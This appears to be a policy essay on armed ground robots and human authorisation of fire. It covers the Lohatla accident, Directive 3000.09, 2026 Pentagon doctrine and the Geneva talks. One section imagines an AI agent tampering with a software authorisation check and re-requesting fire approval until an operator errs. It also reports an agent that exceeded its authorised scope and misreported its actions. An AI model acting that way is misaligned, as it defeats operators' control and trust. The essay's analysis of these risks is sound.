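On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The gun had a crew of four soldiers, so it was not an armed ground robot as defined here, although people often cite the accident as a case of a robot killing its own side. The accident shows that a mechanical fault can kill people even when a crew is in charge of the firing.

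Mosiuoa Lekota (2007), then South Africa's defence minister, described the accident in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*. Eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, all facing targets at least 1,500 metres away. The crews had set them to manual, meaning they aimed each gun and then clamped the barrel in place. The gun at the right-hand end stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing, which was normal practice. When its gunners resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired a burst along the row.

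Accounts of the burst differ. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that Lekota told parliament the gun fired 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second. That would be at least 120 shots a second from a single barrel, which is not believable for a cannon of this kind. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. Even at that slower rate, a gunner who needed one second to notice the swing and stop firing would have prevented only the last four shells.

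People immediately suspected the software. ITWeb quoted Richard Young, the head of a defence computing company, who said he had watched one of these guns go out of control several times during firing trials. The testers had strung a rope between steel poles to stop the gun swinging, but it knocked the poles down. Young had also heard that the manufacturer, Oerlikon, had warned that the gun was not designed for fully automatic control.

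Jim O'Halloran, an air-defence specialist at the publisher Jane's, disagreed. In Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007), he called the incident "a very tragic accident, but it is not a robot gone out of control". He thought a jammed shell had gone off and ignited the rest of the ammunition, which sent the turret spinning.

The official inquiry agreed with O'Halloran that the cause was mechanical, but found a different fault. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that the connection broke between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun from side to side. The lever was part of what the board called the hand-motor actuator, so it presumably switched the gun between turning by hand and turning by motor. If so, the crew could have set the gun to manual while the motor could still turn it.

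The board also learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Inspectors then found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns. Eight guns picked at random from those 48 would include at least one with a sheared pin about 87 per cent of the time. Yet Lekota said that all eight guns had fired between 500 and 800 rounds each in an exercise a day or two before the accident. A gun can evidently work well for hundreds of rounds when a part that holds it in place has failed or is close to failing.

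The evidence for a mechanical cause is fairly strong, since the broken pins are physical evidence and the police reached the same conclusion as the army. The finding that nobody was negligent is harder to accept on trust. Young argued that the end-stops, which keep the gun from turning outside a set arc and cut its power if it starts to, can't have been in place. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition politician, later raised a similar question about the gun's fixed safety pins. According to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, he was still demanding that the government publish the full report after Lekota left office.

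### A fault during a burst

According to Lekota, the gunners had just resumed firing when the gun swung, so they had already decided to fire and the fault changed only where the shells went. Firing authorisation would give a robot's operator no better protection in that situation. Authorisation controls whether the gun fires, and an operator who approves a burst at a treeline cannot withdraw approval in the fraction of a second the barrel takes to swing away.

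A turret may be more likely to swing by itself while its gun is firing, because recoil shakes wires loose and strains pins. Suppose a turret swings by itself once in 1,000 hours of use, and its operator fires for 36 seconds in each hour, or 1 per cent of the time. If the swings are unrelated to firing, one will happen during a burst only once in 100,000 hours. But if firing triggers the fault, every swing will happen during a burst, which means once in 1,000 hours.

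Metal end-stops would help at Lohatla or on a fence. On a vehicle, the designer could add a sensor that compares where the barrel is pointing with where the operator aimed it, and cuts the firing circuit if they differ by more than a degree or two. The sensor would react much faster than a person, but it would also interrupt some legitimate bursts, for instance when the vehicle lurches, and a broken sensor could disarm the gun.

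The hill incident is simpler because the trigger played no part in it. A burnt-out motor let SWORDS slide backwards, and a heavier machine could crush somebody in the same way even with its gun unloaded.

### When the person makes the mistake

Human authorisation guards against misidentification only if the operator notices the error, and operators who defer to the software's label notice fewer errors. SWORDS provided no such label, so an operator who mistook a farmer for a fighter would also be the person authorising the shot. A human-in-the-loop gun with recognition software has at least two chances to identify the target correctly, provided the operator checks the label, while a teleoperated gun has only one unless another person is watching.

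Shay lists the US Army's basic rules for soldiers, such as fighting only enemy combatants and not harming those who surrender, and remarks that even humans can find them difficult to apply. She was writing about Iraq and Afghanistan, where fighters were often hard to tell from civilians. She believed no robotic control system in 2010 could make such distinctions, and she didn't think a camera on a remote gun solved the problem for its operator either.

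An operator may also notice that something is wrong and approve the shot anyway. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military uses of AI, mentions a common objection that decision-support software may worsen action bias, the tendency to prefer doing something to doing nothing, as well as automation bias. The main protection firing authorisation provides is that nothing happens while the operator is unsure. An operator who finds waiting uncomfortable, and has a marked target on the screen, will give up some of that protection.

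An operator's ability to notice an error depends on the picture the robot's sensors provide. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper on what it means to be in control, lists several ways in which sensing can fail, including distortion, too little detail and information that arrives late. For instance, a wide-angle lens can make a man look further away than he is. That distortion, a coarse thermal image or a late video feed could lead even an attentive, well-trained operator to authorise the wrong shot.

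### When the command comes from someone else

Requiring the operator to authorise firing works only if no one else can issue the command. If an enemy can issue it, the enemy becomes the human in the loop, and the robot will fire as its designers intended.

A robot can check whether a command carries the right credentials, but not who is sitting at the terminal. An enemy who captures a control station with the operator still logged in may therefore not need to break into anything. Some makers point out that the gun never fires without an order. This safeguard keeps the robot from firing on its own, but it protects against a takeover only if the attacker can neither produce a valid order nor change the software that checks whether orders are valid.

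An enemy can also take over only part of the system. One who controls the wheels but not the gun can steal the robot, or drive it across a border and let its owner take the blame. If the enemy can alter the video, they don't need to control the gun, because an honest operator may then authorise a shot at the wrong person. This is misidentification caused deliberately, and the enemy has designed the error to be hard to notice.

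To limit the damage, armies can cancel a terminal's authority as soon as they know it is lost, require a second person in another place to approve fire, and keep the circuit that arms the gun separate from the computer that drives the vehicle. But approval from two places requires two working links, which are hard to maintain on a front line full of jammers.

There seems to be no well-documented public case of an enemy taking over an armed ground robot and firing it, so it's hard to judge how likely this is. For most enemies, jamming the robot or blowing it up must be far easier. That could change as software attacks become easier. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity. The company said that, with the right tools and access, the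 model could find unknown weaknesses in secure systems and develop attacks on them without a person directing each step. This claim is about computer systems in general, and a military radio network may be harder to reach.

### Could the robot have aims of its own?

SWORDS could not have pursued a goal of its own. Shay divides a robot into sensors, a processor and actuators, which move the robot or let it act on its surroundings. When the robot is teleoperated, a person controls the actuators. If the operator pushes the joystick left, the program turns the turret left. The program contains no description of a completed mission and does not compare plans, so it has no goal that a stop command could interfere with.

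Some automation doesn't change this. Shay gives the example of a remotely driven robot that stops four inches from a wall and won't go closer even if its operator tells it to. The program overrides the operator's command, but only by following a single fixed rule, like a lift that won't close its doors on somebody's arm.

Self-driving software comes closer to having a goal. It searches for the route that minimizes time and risk, and if its programmers haven't included a penalty for crossing a border, it may choose a route through a neighbouring country. This is the kind of badly specified goal that people worry about in AI. But the program can only choose routes, so it can't also alter the position reports sent to the operator.

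A robot run by a general AI agent would raise a new question. Such an agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that takes an instruction in ordinary words, plans how to carry it out, acts with the tools it has, checks the result and tries again. Published accounts of the armed robots in Korea, Israel and Ukraine don't describe an agent of this kind controlling a weapon. Suppose an army connected one to a tracked robot and told it to keep a sector clear. Its tools might include the robot's tracks and cameras, a small drone, a text channel to the operator and a button that requests permission to fire.

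If the agent can't access the firing circuit, it can't shoot without the operator. If authorisation is a function on the computer the agent uses, the protection works only as long as the agent doesn't tamper with that function. A separate circuit therefore matters much more here than on a remotely driven gun, whose software isn't carrying out a plan that a locked trigger could block.

A separate circuit still leaves the agent in charge of nearly everything that comes before the shot. It decides where the robot goes, which picture the operator sees, how to describe the person in it, and when to ask. It can also ask again. Suppose an operator wrongly approves a harmless person 5 per cent of the time. If the agent treats a refusal as a failed step, moves to a new angle and sends another request, and the operator judges each request afresh, the chance of at least one wrong approval in *n* requests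 is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

For ten requests, that is about 40 per cent. This can happen without the agent having any ill will or wish to deceive, because trying again after a setback is what makes such programs useful. An army could require a second operator to review repeat requests about the same person, but it would need a reliable way to recognise that person, which is difficult with thermal images.

Some evidence suggests that general AI agents don't yet reliably stay within the limits people set. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a software agent not connected to any robot, after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and that it had become less likely to give up when a task got hard. An army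 would want that persistence in a robot sent beyond radio range, but would also want the robot to stop as soon as an operator told it to.

This is only indirect evidence about weapons. The model was meant for office work and programming, and an army would presumably give a robot's agent fewer tools and a narrower task. But the agent would be operating a machine gun outdoors, where nobody can undo a mistake by restoring a backup.

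### Does the trigger settle the matter?

The makers' case is strongest for the small, teleoperated robots they were describing. The worst thing such a robot is likely to do is fire its gun, and a passing software error won't make it fire if the firing circuit needs a human command. Gizmodo argued that SWORDS would point the wrong way and fire by itself only after a sequence of malfunctions. That seems right, although one malfunction can be enough when a person is already firing, as happened at Lohatla.

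Critics reply that a soldier's control of the trigger controls only the shot, not the robot's movement, the selection of its targets or later changes to its software. The US Army's conduct supports them on movement. Its officers knew that SWORDS had never fired by itself and that a soldier controlled the trigger, but they evidently thought this wasn't enough, because they still weighed the robots down with sandbags.

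Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they point out that people can lose it at one level while keeping it at another. This distinction helps describe the disagreement, since the soldiers with SWORDS lost control of where it pointed or rolled but kept control of whether it fired. The paper also argues that people can lose control without any machine gaining it, through software far below superhuman ability, and a fault as simple as a broken solder joint can have the same effect.

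Shay went further than most critics by opposing armed ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan even with a person making every decision to fire. She argued that they would make violations of the law of armed conflict more likely, undermine a campaign that depended on winning over the population, and conflict with the ethics of the military profession. She acknowledged that an armed robot might save the lives of the soldiers outside a building, but said this was not the only consideration. Very little of her case depends on the robot going rogue, so fixing its technical faults would not answer most of her objections.

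The two camps are sometimes arguing about different machines. Wood and colleagues warn that criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another. Fear of software with its own aims is no reason to ban a remotely driven gun. Nor should people trust a robot run by an agent because remotely driven guns have a good record, even if it has the same tracks and machine gun and is advertised with the same claim about human control.

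An army can turn one type of robot into another by changing only its software. It could buy a teleoperated robot, add target recognition the next year and add an agent that plans its missions the year after. The operator would still press the same button, but the software would make more of the decisions leading up to it. After the Lohatla accident, the South African board of inquiry recommended that the army redesign its guns and put them through a new operational test before accepting them again. An army could likewise retest a robot as a new weapon after each major software update, especially to see what it does when the operator refuses permission to fire. Soldiers would then wait longer for updates, including those that fix dangerous faults.

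## Do military rules and treaty talks require a human in the loop?

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, doesn't require a human in the loop. On paper, it already requires the armed forces to retest a robot after a major software change, and to seek fresh approval for an autonomous weapon if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those that officials approved. No treaty requires a human in the loop either, although diplomats in Geneva agreed in November 2026 to spend two years writing an instrument on autonomous weapons.

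### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's central rule is that designers must leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes an earlier government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. The primer adds that human judgment means people making broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control of it. A commander who carefully decides where and when to use a gun that chooses its own targets, then switches it on, could satisfy this rule.

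American policy therefore doesn't ban any degree of autonomy, but it requires extra approval for some autonomous weapons. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before the forces field it. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, and will stop or ask an operator if it can't.

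Whether a gun needs these signatures depends mainly on who selects the target and on whether the target is a person or a piece of equipment:

| What the gun does | Category in the directive | Senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Fires only at targets an operator has selected, and has no other mode | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Shoots down drones attacking a staffed base while an operator watches | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
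| Shoots down drones attacking an uncrewed vehicle while an operator watches | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Shoots people it has selected itself while an operator watches | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Shoots people it has selected itself with nobody watching | Autonomous | Yes |

All of these guns still have to pass ordinary testing and a legal review. But a tracked robot could have a mode that shoots at attacking drones without a person approving the shot, and the three senior officials would not have to review that mode.

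The directive is stricter about weapons with several modes. South Korea's Super aEgis II turret can operate fully autonomously, though its buyers reportedly chose not to use that mode. In the United States, the turret would still need senior approval because it has an autonomous mode.

The directive is also fairly strict about what counts as selecting a target. An operator may select a particular formation of tanks, but not a type of tank. An officer who tells a robot to fire on "anything in that treeline until dawn" or "any vehicle on this road" hasn't selected targets in this sense, so the robot counts as autonomous. The 2023 text drops the older sentence that barred human-in-the-loop weapons from picking new targets after losing their communications link. This probably changes little, since a weapon designed to do that would count as autonomous anyway.

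Two gaps matter more. First, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", although the department must now notify Congress of any waiver. Urgency can also lead to poor engineering. The Army official responsible for SWORDS blamed its faults on an urgent request from the field. Second, the directive covers weapons but not the separate software that may find and rank targets for them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system.

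### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon didn't announce the change, but Bloomberg News obtained the document and reported on it in June, in an article that NDTV carried. The doctrine describes current practice as human-in-the-loop, meaning that a person initiates actions, and predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

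These passages are in a chapter about the future, so they don't authorise any gun to fire by itself today. The same document warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and says that complete reliance on AI would raise serious moral and legal dilemmas. Still, under official doctrine, targeting is now expected to move toward human-on-the-loop control.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year. No new directive appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a text without publishing it. The law requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so some members of Congress could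 know of a revision before the public does.

The memorandum gives some idea of a revision's aims. It calls for agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adopt only AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, and doesn't call for a person to approve each shot. A gun that fires unless a supervisor stops it could therefore meet that definition if the supervisor has enough time to intervene.

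A week later, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to object to the speed of the rewrite (Gallego, 2026). He feared that weaker safeguards would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. An adversary would then have a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. Requiring an operator to authorise firing would prevent this kind of escalation only if the operator noticed the deception.

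Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon and on the automation-bias experiments, is less worried. He told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, but that it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions to use force into law.

A U.S. Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and spell out some of what that requires (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses.

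The Senate's text would be a real improvement on the directive's flexible phrase, and the near-miss records could help find faults before they kill anybody. But supervision and intervention can still mean human-on-the-loop control. The House version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. In the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's text would survive.

### "Always in the loop"

Asked about the new doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

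The statement about critical decisions is hard to test because the department can decide which decisions are critical. It might count approving a raid, but not each burst of fire during the raid. The statement about selecting targets is clearer, but it's hard to reconcile with Patriot, which crews were typically still using in automatic mode against ballistic missiles around 2020. That statement may be literally true if the department doesn't count Patriot's older software as AI.

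Another official went further, telling NOTUS that Directive 3000.09 maintains that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive contains no such rule, and it exempts some weapons that engage targets by themselves from the senior review.

Even if every American strike has a person in the loop, that person may have bad information. In February 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces hit a girls' school that they had mistaken for a military site. More than 100 people died, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. Planners had used an AI targeting system, but NOTUS reports that outdated data was apparently to blame. The government hasn't released its findings. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, declined to discuss the strike but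 said there must be "appropriate human judgment at every level", which repeats the directive's flexible wording.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an AI company whose models it used on classified networks, shows that it at least wanted to keep the option of using AI models in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in such weapons, and the Pentagon later declared the company a national security threat. If the department were certain that it would always keep a human in the loop, it would have lost little by accepting that particular safeguard. But it also had a reason to object even if it didn't want autonomous guns, since no army likes a supplier to decide which lawful operations it may carry out.

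Policies also depend on the people who carry them out. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about a 2021 memo on responsible AI, which is separate from Directive 3000.09. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the memo, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten positions.

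The sample was only ten projects, some were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to comply. But a gun that works well in testing can fail in a new environment, so not knowing whether anyone will monitor it is a serious gap.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of experts from the member states drafts possible rules.

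By September 2026 the group's draft had come closer to an agreement than anything in recent years, according to a Washington Post report relayed in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. In the final stage, the American and Russian delegations secured the removal of a requirement that a person verify a target identified by AI before a strike, requirements that weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably", and a provision on ethical considerations.

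The deleted verification rule came closer than anything else in the draft to requiring a human in the loop. It would have ruled out the fifth level of Sharkey's scale, where the program selects and attacks targets alone, and probably the fourth, where a person has only a short time to veto an attack. Taken literally, it might also have outlawed the automatic modes that at least 30 countries use against incoming missiles. Negotiators could have exempted those modes, much as Directive 3000.09 does.

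It's harder to see why the United States would object to reliability, since the White House memorandum requires reliable AI and the directive requires weapons to "function as anticipated". The American government evidently accepts these standards when it interprets them itself. But once they are in an international text, other governments can accuse it of breaking them, for instance after a robot shoots the wrong person on a border.

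At their Seventh Review Conference in November, the convention's members told the expert group to develop an instrument within two years and recommend its legal form. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was "still open", according to Anews. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to finish one by the end of 2026.

### Who wants what

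Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported such rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Brazil's ambassador complained that the technology was moving faster than the diplomacy. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the outcome weakened, and campaigners warned that each delay gives armies more time to field weapons before rules exist.

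The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a binding treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict all others. It also argues that people must keep control over decisions to use force.

For ground robots, the ICRC's proposal would ban a sentry gun that selects and shoots intruders by itself. It would allow a teleoperated machine gun, and presumably a turret that shoots down drones, subject to limits. The American directive also distinguishes between human targets and equipment, but it would require approval from three senior officials for such a sentry gun rather than ban it.

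The American case against a ban is partly humanitarian. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the government argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. This may well be true of a missile aimed at a radar station, but it is much less convincing for a gun that has to tell a farmer from a soldier at night. American officials have also cited competition, saying they may have to develop such weapons if rivals do.

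Russia is fighting an enemy that uses robots by the thousand, and it probably does not want to give up a possible way to counter them. Israel relies on human operators to fire its tower guns on the Gaza fence, yet its government opposed the proposal for binding rules. An army can keep a human in the loop because it suits its needs and still not want to promise to do so.

Counts of how many states want rules vary widely, mostly because they measure support for different things:

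- About 30 countries have called for a pre-emptive ban, according to the Congressional Research Service.
- In September 2025, 42 states advocated "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.
- Around 100 backed binding rules at the November conference.
- In a vote at the UN General Assembly shortly before it, 163 backed a resolution calling on states to negotiate an instrument.

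So the demand with the most support is also the least specific. "Meaningful human control" is also less specific than it sounds. Britain uses the phrase too, but its defence ministry says it achieves such control through "context-appropriate human involvement", which allows nearly as much discretion as the American wording. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. None of these phrases requires a person to approve each shot.

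Supporters of a treaty have to choose between a strong text that the main military powers will probably refuse and a weak one that those powers might sign. In the 1990s, governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines negotiated their own treaty outside the CCW, which the United States and Russia never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might pressure manufacturers and smaller armies, but it wouldn't bind the countries whose robots are most likely to meet on a border.

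### When the other side may already have switched

A government can sincerely intend to keep a human in the loop and still give it up if it thinks a rival has done so. Suppose it believes there is a probability *p* that the rival's guns now fire without approval. If they do and its own guns still wait for an operator, it expects to suffer a loss *L* in battle. If it removes its own operators, it avoids that loss but accepts a cost *C* from mistaken shots and the crises they cause. It will be tempted to switch when

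*p* × *L* > *C*

With invented values of 100 for *L* and 20 for *C*, a 20 per cent suspicion that the rival has switched is enough, even if it hasn't. If the rival reasons the same way, news that one side is preparing to switch will raise the other's suspicion.

The loss *L* depends on what the gun is for. A delay of a few seconds could be fatal against several fast drones, but it usually matters little against one man crossing open ground. If *L* is only 25, the government should keep its operators unless it is more than 80 per cent sure that the rival has removed its own. The commitment to human approval is therefore likely to be firmer for border guns facing people on foot than for counter-drone turrets. The danger is that an army buys a turret to defend against drones and then uses it against targets on the ground.

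American documents already assume a high *p*. The June memorandum states that competitors use autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and the targeting doctrine cites adversaries' progress as a reason full autonomy may become necessary. These claims could be used to justify removing human operators, though neither document commits the United States to doing so.

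The Pentagon is also reorganising to buy such weapons faster. In September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should start operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Army has ordered faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and autonomous fires (weapons such as artillery and rockets) by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. An "autonomous" combat vehicle may only drive itself, so these orders don't show that anyone plans to remove the human from the firing decision. But they do mean that many more robots will soon need only a software change to fire without a human decision.

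### Could anyone check?

Mutual suspicion would matter less if each side could verify what the other's guns do. But human control is much harder to inspect than the number of missiles or the size of a gun barrel because it may be only a setting, as the long dispute over South Korea's SGR-A1 shows.

Even a country's own citizens learn little about how its autonomous weapons are reviewed. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon refused to comment on whether any particular weapon had undergone the directive's review. Congress has access to information that foreign governments do not. Besides the notices of waivers and policy changes, its defence committees must receive a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

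As a partial check, a treaty could require a separate firing circuit that software can't bypass and that an inspector could examine and seal. This would make secret changes slower and easier to discover. But it wouldn't show that the person holding the firing control looks at the target, and armies would be reluctant to let a rival study their weapons closely enough to seal them.

Event logs could help after an incident. To make them harder to rewrite unnoticed, an army could send its neighbour a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone altered the log. If a robot shot someone, the army could then release that day's log and the neighbour could check it against the code. The method can't detect a log that was false when the robot recorded it. If the army refused to release the log, the neighbour could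 still learn something from the refusal.

Behaviour in combat also provides some evidence. If guns repeatedly open fire within half a second of a target appearing, a person is probably not judging each target. The same is true if a robot with only a radio link keeps engaging new targets while jammers block every frequency it uses. Captured robots may reveal their firing circuits and software. But an army that wanted to hide full autonomy could program a delay of several seconds before firing, and this evidence arrives only after the shooting has started.

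Rules about where robots may go are much easier to check than rules requiring a human in the loop, because a neighbouring state can't see whether a remote operator is paying attention. With a drone or a good pair of binoculars, it can see whether armed robots stay 500 metres back from a border, and it can complain on the day they don't.
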